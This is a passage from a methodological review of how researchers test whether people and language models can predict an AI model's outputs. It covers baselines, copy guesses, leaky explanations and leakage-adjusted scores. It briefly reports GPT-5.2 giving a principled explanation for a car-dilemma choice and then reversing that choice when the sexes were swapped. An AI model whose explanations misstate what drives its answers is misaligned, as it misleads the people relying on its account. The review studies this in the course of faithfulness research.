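The overlap varies with the subject and the model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. People's success on each image correlated only weakly with any one model's (0.26 to 0.34), but the models' results correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84). This overlap between models becomes a problem when a language model takes the participant's place.

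A raw count of shared successes and failures exaggerates the overlap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. To correct for this, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses error consistency, a form of Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above the level expected from independent errors by the maximum possible excess. On a balanced set the expected level is 50%, so the reader whose own answers score 70% has a kappa of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4.

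### Measuring people's own answers

The direct remedy is to have people do the task unaided before they predict the model's output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did this with 20 items from each of two datasets. Participants first classified the items themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. The rate at which each person's own answers match the model's can then serve as that person's baseline. If someone's own answers match on 70% of items and their predictions on 74%, they have shown four points of insight, not the 24 that a comparison with 50% would suggest.

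The baseline also matters because the same study chose samples on which every method was between 80% and 90% accurate, rather than balancing its items. Always guessing that the method was correct would therefore have scored between 80% and 90%.

People who give their own answer first may stick to it when they predict the classifier's. A separate group can supply the unaided answers instead, though the baseline is then an average rather than each participant's own. These answers can also guide the choice of items. If readers are 95% accurate on the reviews the classifier gets right, the researcher can pick classifier errors on reviews that 95% of readers judge correctly, which brings the own-answer guess back to 50%. But the test then leaves out the mistakes the classifier shares with people and covers only the more surprising ones.

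Another approach is to choose a subject on which participants have no useful answer of their own. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used a classifier that told apart two similar Japanese characters in old cursive handwriting, and described the characters to participants as "moon" and "sun" symbols. They also followed Hase and Bansal's design, using the same 12 images, three from each cell, for everyone in every round.

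Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an invented task in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves and predicted whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, which was hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch without showing which class it indicated. Both classes were equally common, so guessing earned 50%. Participants averaged 69.0% with an accurate heat map and 52.5% with one that overlapped the right stretch by only 55%. They could not have had prior knowledge of the curves, so the 19 points above chance are much better evidence of learning than the same score on film reviews would be.

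Baer and colleagues did not need to balance correct and incorrect items, because nobody could tell the true class from the curve alone. Their AI was a simulation that was never wrong, so the test can't show whether people foresee a model's mistakes.

### Separating the truth from the apparent answer

The apparent-answer guess also remains effective after balancing. In the earlier example, it matched 90% of the classifier's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so it would score 75% on a balanced set.

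To make this guess fail, the researcher has to sort the items by a third property, whether the apparent answer matches the true one. The table shows the four possibilities for a favourable review.

| True label | Apparent answer | Classifier's output | Assume-correct guess | Apparent-answer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Right | Right |
| Positive | Negative | Positive | Right | Wrong |
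| Positive | Positive | Negative | Wrong | Wrong |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Wrong | Right |

Unfavourable reviews mirror these, making eight combinations. If the set contains equal numbers of each, the majority, assume-correct and apparent-answer guesses all score 50%. Balancing can shrink the set a lot. The 200-review example would supply only about four reviews for its rarest combination, so the balanced set would have about 32 reviews.

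The researcher also needs a rule for the apparent answer that doesn't depend on the target model. For film reviews, the apparent answer could be the label that people choose after a one-second glance. Setting this rule is easier with chatbots, because the researcher can write the misleading suggestion into the question. With four options, the true answer can be A, the user's suggestion B and the chatbot's answer C. Only a participant who knows something more specific about the chatbot will predict C more often than chance.

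A classifier with a known bias provides items on which guessing the correct label often fails. Colin and colleagues used one that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It had misclassified half of the images they showed, so participants could predict its outputs by noticing the background but not by recognising the animal. In the last of three sessions, participants who learned without explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of its outputs. Those who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that influenced the output, correctly predicted 84.1%.

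### More than two labels

With more than two labels, comparing scores with chance can be misleading. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into four kinds of animal, gives each label equally often, and is right on half of the items. A constant guess scores 25%, but a participant who always names the true animal scores 50%. Someone who compares that score with the 25% chance level will wrongly think that the participant understands the classifier.

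To bring the accuracy of the assume-correct guess down to 25%, items must be drawn equally from all 16 combinations of true label and output. The classifier is then right on only a quarter of the items, and each wrong label is equally common for each animal. The two-label design does the same with four combinations. This becomes impractical with many labels because some combinations hardly ever occur. For example, a classifier may often label a wolf as a husky but never as a goldfish.

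Colin and colleagues suggest turning such a task into a choice between one label and all the others, so that participants predict only whether the output will be "husky" or "something else". The four-cell method then works as before, but the test no longer distinguishes between the other labels.

A third possibility is to hide the names of the labels. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a picture of a bird with four heat maps, each explaining one possible species, and had to pick the species that the model had predicted. They did not see the species' names, and few people could have recognised the species from the picture anyway. With Grad-CAM's heat maps, participants identified the model's output on 69.2% of the pictures it got right and 53.6% of those it got wrong. With BagNet, a classifier that builds its own heat maps, the scores were 50.4% and 30.0%. The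 last score is close to the 25% chance level, which a single average would have hidden.

### Finding enough errors

A test set balanced between right and wrong answers is hard to build for a good model, because the model makes few errors. If a model is right 97% of the time, the researcher has to screen about 1,670 items to find 50 errors. If those errors must be split evenly between false positives and false negatives, and one kind is twice as common as the other, the researcher has to screen about 2,500 items.

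The need for items that the model often gets wrong already affects which tasks researchers study. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their main analysis because the model answered 98.3% of them correctly. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 tests and kept only those on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time. Colin and colleagues wanted a standard photograph classifier to be wrong on half of the items, so they picked two species it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. On those photographs, none of the six explanation methods improved people's predictions. This result comes from one difficult pair and may not hold for the classifier's other mistakes.

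When a classifier's errors are rare, wrong labels also account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose a two-way classifier is right 97% of the time, but 1% of the labels in the pool are wrong. About 3.9% of the items will look like errors, and about a quarter of those will be correct outputs with a bad label. Careful readers will agree with the classifier on these items, which will raise their scores for predicting its mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested people on 400 images that a classifier had misclassified and judged that the label might be wrong for 17 of them. Their classifier was right only about 79% of the time, and the proportion of doubtful labels would be higher for a more accurate one. Checking the label of every error before it goes into the test is therefore worthwhile.

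### Weighting scores back to natural rates

A balanced set makes errors much more common than users would ever meet, so the score on it does not show how well someone would predict the model in ordinary use. The researcher can estimate this by weighting. If a participant predicts the output on a share s₁ of the items that the model gets right and a share s₀ of those it gets wrong, the expected score at the model's natural accuracy *m* is

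m·s₁ + (1 − m)·s₀

A participant who scores 80% on items the model answers correctly and 60% on items it gets wrong has a balanced score of 70%, well above the score from independent guessing. If the model is normally right 85% of the time, the participant's weighted score is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 77%, which is below the 85% that the assume-correct guess would score.

The 70% is evidence that the participant can tell something about when the model fails, provided that shared errors and appearances don't explain it. The 77% means that acting on this knowledge for every item would lose more points than it gained, because the participant wrongly expects an error on one in five of the many items that the model gets right. If they still scored 60% on the model's errors, they would need to score above about 89% on the items it gets right to beat the assume-correct guess.

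The weighted score only estimates how well the participant would do in practice. People who know that half of the items are errors look for errors, and would presumably predict fewer of them if they knew that only 15% were. Weighting also assumes that the test items are a random sample of their cell. If the researcher also balanced the apparent answer, each of the eight combinations needs its own natural frequency as a weight. A set like the fox photographs can't be weighted to represent the classifier's performance on photographs in general, because it contains only two of the classifier's labels.

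### Testing people on errors alone

Some researchers use only items that the model got wrong. Shen and Huang showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, gave them the correct label, and told them that the classifier had made a mistake. Workers had to pick the classifier's label from five options, and the other four were random labels from its list of 1,000. Guessing the correct label doesn't work because it isn't among the options, and random guessing scores 20%.

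Some workers also saw heat maps from three explanation methods. In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 81% of the time without heat maps and 73% with them. But the two groups saw different images, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used 200 new images for both groups and assigned each worker to only one group. Heat maps again lowered accuracy, from 73% to 63%.

Accuracy fell mainly on two kinds of error. It dropped from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when it had relied on the setting, such as labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when the picture showed no curtain.

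The high scores without heat maps suggest that the options made the test easy. Four labels picked at random from 1,000 will rarely resemble the photograph, so a worker can often find the classifier's answer by choosing the label that best fits the photograph. This apparent-answer guess would work best on errors between things that look alike, where workers scored highest. The heat maps may have lowered scores partly by drawing attention away from this shortcut. Taking the wrong options from the classifier's runners-up would make the guess much less effective.

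Telling people that the model is wrong also removes part of the prediction task. With a two-way classifier, anyone who knew the true label would have nothing left to predict. With many labels, the test measures whether people can say which mistake the model made, but not whether they could have predicted that it would make one. Shen and Huang's classifier was right on 78.67% of images, so their results concern about a fifth of its behaviour. Their workers made no predictions on the other images, so the score can't be reweighted to represent all of the classifier's outputs.

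## Counterfactual items and copying the model's first answer

Participants in counterfactual simulation have already seen the output on the original input, so they can also guess, without any understanding of the model, that the output will stay the same. This copy guess can score well because small edits often don't change the output.

### What copying earns

The score from copying the model's first answer equals the share of altered inputs on which the output stays the same. If a researcher edits 100 film reviews and the classifier gives 75 of them the same label as before, copying scores 75%. If the researcher picks the edits so that the label changes on exactly half of them, as Hase and Bansal did, copying scores 50%.

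With two labels, always predicting a change scores 1 − *s*, which beats copying when the output changes on more than half of the items. Participants therefore have to beat the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*.

A participant who is right on a share *u* of the unchanged items and a share *c* of the changed ones scores

s·u + (1 − s)·c

The table applies this to three rules and to an invented participant who has some insight into the classifier.

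| Strategy | Unchanged items | Changed items | Total if s = 0.75 | Total if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy guess | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Always predicting a change | 0% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Copying on a random 80% of items | 80% | 20% | 65% | 50% |
| Participant with some insight | 84% | 48% | 75% | 66% |

The participant with some insight ties with the copy guess in the first set and is 16 points ahead in the balanced set. The two middle columns are the same in both sets, so they are worth reporting whatever the balance. Their figures add up to 100% for someone who copies at random, however often, and to 132% for the participant with some insight.

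Balancing changed and unchanged items does not stop the older strategies from working. Assuming the classifier is correct still scores 85% if the classifier is right on 85% of the edited reviews. To bring both this guess and copying the first answer down to 50%, the researcher needs equal numbers of all eight combinations of original output, new output and new true label.

Even after that balancing, a participant can assume that the classifier will be right on the edited review if it was right on the original, and wrong if it was wrong. This rule scores well if the classifier keeps making the same mistake, for instance on sarcastic reviews. Controlling for it would mean balancing the original true label too, which makes 16 combinations. Calculating the rule's score on the chosen items and reporting it is usually easier.

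### Hong and Roth's seven kinds of follow-up

The study that contained the cheetah question allows a rough check on how much copying explains. Hong and Roth took 50 yes/no questions from a collection that requires some background knowledge ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is typical) and paired each with seven follow-ups. Three language models wrote one follow-up each. The other four came from more controlled changes:

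- swapping a key term for a synonym or a broader term
- strengthening or weakening a word, such as "all" to "some"
- adding one or two relevant facts
- adding an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer, so that a question about whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan now supposes a sea level 4,000 metres higher

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The first column of numbers below shows how often the model's answer to the follow-up matched its answer to the original question, which is the accuracy of always copying the first answer.

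| Follow-up | Answer stayed the same | People, no explanation | People, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause | 46.6% | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 65.1% | 76% | 82% |
| Synonym or broader term | 59.9% | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker word | 60.3% | 82% | 84% |
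| All seven | 54.0% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The comparison is imperfect because Hong and Roth apparently calculated the first column over their full question sets, not the 50 questions people saw, and they do not say which model's answers it describes. The average of 54.0% is a simple mean of the seven rows.

Copying could explain much of the order of the scores. People did best on the three types where the answer stayed the same most often, and worst on the type where it changed most often. But copying can't explain the size of the differences, because the copy guess's accuracy varies by only 18 points across the types, while people's accuracy varies by 46. On the questions with a stronger or weaker word, people were right 82% of the time, when copying would have been right about 60% of the time. Presumably, many of them could answer "Do some birds fly?" themselves and expected GPT-4 to get it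 right, which is the own-answer guess.

The "if" questions had the opposite result. People scored 36%, which is worse than copying every time (47%) or predicting a change every time (53%). Some wrote that they couldn't tell how GPT-4 would treat the new condition, but if they were only guessing, they should have scored about 50%. Hong and Roth do not split the scores to show whether people expected reversals that did not happen or missed ones that did. The result may be partly bad luck. Each question type seems to have had 50 guesses in each phase, and coin tosses would get 18 or fewer right about 3% of the time.

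Someone who knew the first column could copy the model's first answer on four of the types and predict a change on the other three, scoring about 56% overall. People without explanations scored about five points higher.

Explanations then raised the human participants' accuracy by two percentage points. The overall percentages fit 215 correct guesses out of 350 without explanations and 222 with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it. Accuracy rose on five types, stayed level on one and fell on one. In the abstract, they write that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". This fits the language models they also used as predictors, whose average gains were between 15 and 32 points. The phrase "modest and uneven", from the body of the paper, describes the human results better. People's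 confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

### Measuring how often predictors copy

Hong and Roth told participants that "same conditions, same answer" was a typical line of reasoning, and some participants' notes show that they used it. But the researchers measured copying only for the language-model predictors, as the share of predictions that repeated the target model's first answer. When the predictors saw GPT-4's explanations, this share fell in 26 of 28 comparisons. Hong and Roth interpret the fall as a reduction in bias.

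A fall in copying is an improvement only if the predictor was copying too much. The target model repeated its first answer about half the time, so a good predictor should copy that answer about half the time. Hong and Roth report how much the share of copied answers changed but not its starting value, so it is unclear whether explanations brought the predictors closer to the right rate or took them past it.

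They also treat copying as clearly undesirable when the model's first answer was wrong. But the predictor's task is to predict the model's next answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and a model that has made a mistake once may well repeat it.

### Predictors that expect too much change

A predictor could also have the opposite bias, towards expecting the answer to change. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and to explain them. Five language models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case. If a predictor expected the judgement to change but it stayed the same, this counted as a false change.

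| Predictor | False changes, no explanation | False changes, with explanation | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 20.4% | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 18.2% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 14.5% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.0% | 13.2% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 11.8% | 79.4% | 84.2% |

Without explanations, the predictors expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where none occurred. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. One plausible cause of these errors is that the instructions told predictors to consider the difference between the two cases, which may make any difference seem important.

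The altered inputs were real records from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Mayne and colleagues balanced them by true label, not by the models' outputs, so copying a model's first answer could score well above 50%. The smallest of the 18 models, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the same answer to almost every input in a dataset. Copying its first answer should therefore have been right nearly every time, but the five predictors averaged only 65.7% for this model without explanations and 69.5% with them.

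If the judgement stayed the same in a share *s* of cases, the improvement in accuracy is *s* times the fall in false changes plus (1 − *s*) times the improvement on cases where the judgement changed. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and false changes fell by 18.4 points. If half of the judgements stayed the same, Qwen3-32B also got about five points better at predicting real changes. If three quarters did, it got about eight points worse at this, and its whole gain in accuracy came from predicting fewer changes. At that share, the gains of all the other predictors except Gemini 3 Flash would also come entirely from predicting fewer changes.

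Explanations can still provide information that the model's first answer does not. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 put most weight on her low pay and junior position for her age and education. In the altered record, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so copying the first answer would have been right only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five predictors were right about both models when they saw each model's own explanation, and wrong about both when the explanations were swapped.

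An explanation can also encourage predictors to copy the model's first answer when the model's answer to the counterfactual is different. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car with failed brakes should carry on or swerve. It chose to carry on, explaining that a car should not actively redirect harm. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes of the people involved, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the first answer again and been wrong.

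### How often an alteration changes the output

The accuracy of copying the model's first answer depends largely on how researchers alter the inputs. In Hong and Roth's data, adding facts changed the answer 35% of the time, and swapping a term or adjusting a word's strength changed it about 40% of the time. Questions written by language models changed it about half the time, so on average the first answer didn't help predict the second.

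Planted hints change the answer less often. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to two-option questions. The predictor saw the model's answer to the question with the hint and had to predict its answer without the hint. One group of hints changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 35% of general-knowledge questions and another on 16%, so copying the answer given with the hint would score 65% and 84%, respectively.

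Hase and Potts therefore score these items with the G-mean, the square root of *u* × *c*, instead of plain accuracy. Anyone who always copies gets a G-mean of zero. Suppose a predictor is right on 80% of the unchanged items and 60% of the changed ones. With the second group of hints, its accuracy would be about 77%, below the 84% for copying, but its G-mean would be 0.69.

Hase and Potts also had a language model write follow-up questions, and kept only those on which the target model and the predictor gave different answers. A predictor that guesses its own answer is therefore always wrong on these questions. But since there were only two options, a predictor that knew about the filter could score 100% by always choosing the option it would not give itself. Nothing suggests that the predictors used this rule, but a human participant who got feedback might discover it.

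*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced the idea of having language models write the follow-ups. It defines an altered input as unsimulatable if a person can't infer the model's output on it from the original input, output and explanation. Mayne and colleagues argue that model-written follow-ups can stray too far from the original question. In an example they take from that paper, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

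A model will usually give the same output when its input has barely changed. In a test with Qwen3-32B as the target model, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped less as the researchers allowed more features to differ from the original input. Edits small enough for the explanation to cover may therefore also be ones on which copying the model's first answer does well.

Some changes are also noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time to both the original and the altered question, and each is asked once, the two answers will differ 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), even though the edit had no effect. No predictor can foresee these changes, and they make copying look worse than it should.

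*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described what a short function returned in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

From each such investigation, Karvonen and colleagues took up to two edits that changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and up to two that changed it by at most 15. The predictor had to say how likely each edit was to matter. Always answering "no change" is therefore not a safe guess, and the edits that made little difference are hard to dismiss because an AI investigator thought them worth testing. However, the test leaves out every edit with an effect between 15 and 50 points.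 Three tools that read the target model's internal activity did not help the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, do better than with the transcript alone.

### Tasks that leave little room for copying

Another way to defeat copying is to ask for the target model's answer in words instead of a choice between two outputs. Hong and Roth's later study did this, changing the question and keeping the passage. Two questions about a passage rarely have the same answer, so copying should earn little. But some questions had no answer in the passage, and the target model could reply "NA". A predictor that always said "NA" would be right as often as the target model gave that reply. The share of "NA" replies would be useful to know, because in both of the example cases that Hong and Roth describe, the explanation moved the prediction to "NA", once correctly and once not.

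*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) asked people to change the model's output. The classifiers in the study judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task and the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so participants' own answers were little help in guessing the classifier's. Each of the 173 participants first guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. They could see the confidence change as they typed.

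Participants earn nothing in this task if they leave the review alone, but they could succeed without any insight into the model by rewriting the review completely. Arora and colleagues therefore told them to preserve the experience that the review described. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. The researchers discarded submissions in which participants had deleted half of the original words or rewritten nearly everything, and checked the rest by hand.

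Participants worked through 20 training reviews, which some groups saw with explanations, and 10 test reviews without explanations. The table shows the results for a classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google. The first column of figures covers all 30 reviews, and the other two cover only the test reviews.

| Explanation in training | Guessed the label | Reversed the label by editing | Average fall in confidence |
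|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients (another way of scoring words) | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but the group with the cue words was significantly better at editing than the group with no explanations. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend editing tasks for comparing explanations.

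The 9.2 points in the first row are the baseline here. Participants had live feedback, so they could try changes until the confidence dropped, and they made 7.5 edits per review on average. An explanation has to improve on this trial and error, just as a prediction has to improve on copying the model's first answer.

The two measures also test different knowledge. People with the cue words could push the classifier towards "genuine" or "fake" but were no better at guessing which label it would give a new review. Knowing that certain words move the output is enough for editing, but predicting the label also requires knowing how the classifier weighs those words against the rest of the review.

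## Keeping explanations from giving the answer away

If an explanation reveals the target model's output, participants can copy it instead of predicting it. Even on a balanced set of film reviews, they can score 100% if the explanations end with statements like "so this review is negative". Researchers therefore also have to control what the explanations contain and when participants see them.

### How explanations leak

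An explanation can leak the answer when participants see it for the same item they have to predict. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, tested a classifier that labels a text by comparing it with stored training examples of each class. Online workers who saw a film-review sentence with the five stored examples that the classifier found most similar named its label correctly 90.0% of the time. With five random examples, they were correct 42.3% of the time. Most people can judge such a sentence unaided, and the classifier was right on about 97% of them, so workers who ignored the random examples would have done far better than 42.3%. They probably took the label from the examples. If the five nearest examples are all favourable reviews, they give away the answer "positive". The simplest control is to explain some items and test people on others, as Hase and Bansal did in forward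 simulation.

A printed probability, like the one LIME reports, gives the answer away most directly, but removing it doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants can still add up LIME's word weights, each of which favors one label or the other, and they will usually arrive at the classifier's label, even a surprising one such as "positive" for the review that "sucks". The researcher can instead show which words mattered without showing which label they favored. Baer and colleagues' heat map similarly marked a stretch of the curve without showing the class.

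Written explanations often restate the label. For a quiz question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, the answer was "exhaustion" and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Even if a researcher removes the label and its synonyms, the form of the sentence may still reveal the answer. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this task, explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to accompany the label "follows", and "A is not a B" the label "contradicts", whatever A and B are.

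An explanation can also leak the answer through its choice of evidence. If a method highlights "poorly acted" and "slow-moving" in a film review, a reader can easily guess that the classifier's output was "negative". *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) includes an extreme case as a control, a "trivial" explanation that highlights the first tenth of the review if the output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. The highlighted words are not chosen for their meaning, but a participant who worked out the code would score 100%. Removing label words does not prevent this kind of leak. One remedy is to show the evidence for every possible label, as Kim and colleagues did when they gave participants four heat maps for four bird species.

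An explanation-only condition detects all these leaks. One group of participants predicts the output from the explanation without seeing the input. If they score 50% on a balanced set with two labels, the explanations alone reveal little about the output. If they score 90%, people who also saw the reviews could have scored as high without reading them.

### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues trained language models, which they call students, to imitate a film-review classifier. Some students saw explanations during training, but none saw them when tested on new reviews. After 1,000 training reviews, students that had never seen explanations matched 91.5% of the classifier's outputs. Students trained with highlights based on the classifier's attention weights, which record how much it drew on each word, matched 93.9%. Those trained with the trivial highlights matched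 only 82.8%, although the same highlights would have received a perfect score in a test that displayed them.

Even this design needs a control for the content of the explanations. With an older, simpler kind of student trained on 4,000 reviews, the trivial highlights raised the score from 71.1% to 77.4%. Highlighting random words raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on which words were highlighted.

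Pruthi and colleagues also tried the design on 30 people. Each read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with an explanation of the classifier's output, and predicted its output on the other 20. The classifier had got half of the reviews wrong. The average score was 68.0% with LIME, 69.0% with attention highlights and 75.0% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people per group. People may learn too little from 40 examples for the effect of an explanation to show up in a study of this size.

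Withholding explanations also means that the test measures what people have learned about the classifier in general, not whether an explanation helps them understand a particular decision. A patient reading why a system flagged their scan needs help with that particular decision. To test for this kind of help, the researcher has to show the explanation alongside the item and deal with the leakage afterwards.

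### Calculating leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score for this situation. The predictor, which can be a person or a program, handles each item in three ways:

1. It predicts the output from the input alone. This input-only baseline removes credit for outputs that anyone could have guessed.
2. It predicts the output from the input and the explanation together.
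3. It predicts the output from the explanation alone. If it is right, the item counts as leaking, and if it is wrong, as non-leaking.

The researcher then calculates, separately for the leaking and the non-leaking items, how much accuracy changes between the input-only prediction and the prediction with the explanation. The adjusted score is the plain average of the two changes, however many items each group contains:

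LAS = ½ × (change on leaking items + change on non-leaking items)

Here is an example with 100 items, of which 90 leak.

| | Items | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 (80.0%) | 88 (97.8%) | +17.8 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 (60.0%) | 3 (30.0%) | −30.0 points |
| All | 100 | 78 (78.0%) | 91 (91.0%) | +13.0 points |

The raw gain is 13 points, so the explanations seem to help. The adjusted score is the average of the two groups' gains, (17.8 − 30.0) ÷ 2, or −6.1. Weighting the groups by size would give the raw 13 points again, because the 90 leaking items would far outweigh the other ten. With equal weights, the ten items whose explanations don't give the answer away count as much as the other 90, and in this example those ten explanations misled the predictor.

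Hase and colleagues used T5, a language model from Google, as the predictor and trained it on the target model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation. Without this step, the predictor relied too heavily on explanations and did worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs, which would have lowered the baseline and exaggerated the apparent benefit of explanations.

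### What the adjusted scores showed

The study used human-written explanations from e-SNLI, which has sentence pairs for the task Sia and colleagues studied, and CoS-E, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. By the predictor's estimate, these explanations leaked the label about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E.

Hase and colleagues also compared four ways of making a model generate explanations of its outputs. The table shows the predictor's accuracy when it saw both the input and the explanation, and the adjusted score in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

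| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: adjusted score | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | +4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | +14.73 ± 3.84 |
| One model answers, and explains from the input only | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| One model answers, and explains to fit its answer | 99.97% | +4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
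| One model explains, then another answers | 93.87% | +0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | +3.76 ± 1.83 |
| One model explains every option, then another chooses | 99.84% | +6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | +10.32 ± 3.39 |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how good these explanations are. On CoS-E, explanations written to fit the model's answer gave the highest accuracy, higher even than human explanations, but their adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero. On e-SNLI, the method with 93.72% accuracy had an adjusted score of −15.83, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor.

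The −15.83 score is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models from two other random starting points, the same method scored −5.55 and −4.66. The score stayed negative, but its size varied widely between training runs, and the interval does not include that variation.

Three of the researchers then checked the automatic predictor by doing its task themselves on 600 items, split between human explanations and those of the best method. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the program's. The correlation was 0.29 for whether the explanation made the prediction on each item better, worse or no different. Explanations corrected the program's prediction on 159 items, but corrected the researchers' on only 50 of these, often because the researchers could already tell the answer from the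 input. The program's scores are therefore some evidence of which method helps people more, but weak evidence of whether a particular explanation would help a person.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality had little connection with the change on each item. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the label.

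### Objections to the adjusted score

The most obvious weakness is that the small non-leaking group carries half the weight. In the example of 100 items, each non-leaking item moves the score by 5 points and each leaking item by about 0.6. If the predictor had answered five of the ten non-leaking items correctly with the explanations, instead of three, the score would have been +3.9 instead of −6.1.

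Pruthi and colleagues point out that the adjusted score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be very high if all but one do. If 99 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 10 points, and the remaining one turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the score is (10 + 100) ÷ 2, or 55. If the remaining one instead turns a right prediction into a wrong one, the score is −45. Researchers who report an adjusted score should therefore also report the size of each group and the change in accuracy within it.

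The leakage test is rough. With two labels, a predictor that learns nothing from an explanation still guesses the right label half the time, so half of the uninformative explanations count as leaking. The non-leaking group consists of explanations from which the predictor guessed the wrong label, either by bad luck or because the explanation pointed to it. Some of these explanations may well also mislead the predictor when it sees the input.

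Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection. Besides sorting items into leaking and non-leaking, they sorted them into up to 100 groups by how probable the explanation alone made the correct label, and the scores typically changed by less than a point. But when the researchers checked 214 items that the program had classed as non-leaking, they could name the label from the explanation alone on 87 of them (41%).

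The score also depends on the predictor. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, the adjusted score of the same human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Sia and colleagues object on principle to any measure that could give the same model and explanation two different scores. This objection matters less when the predictor is a sample of the people who will use the system, because the test is then meant to show what those people can learn from the explanation.

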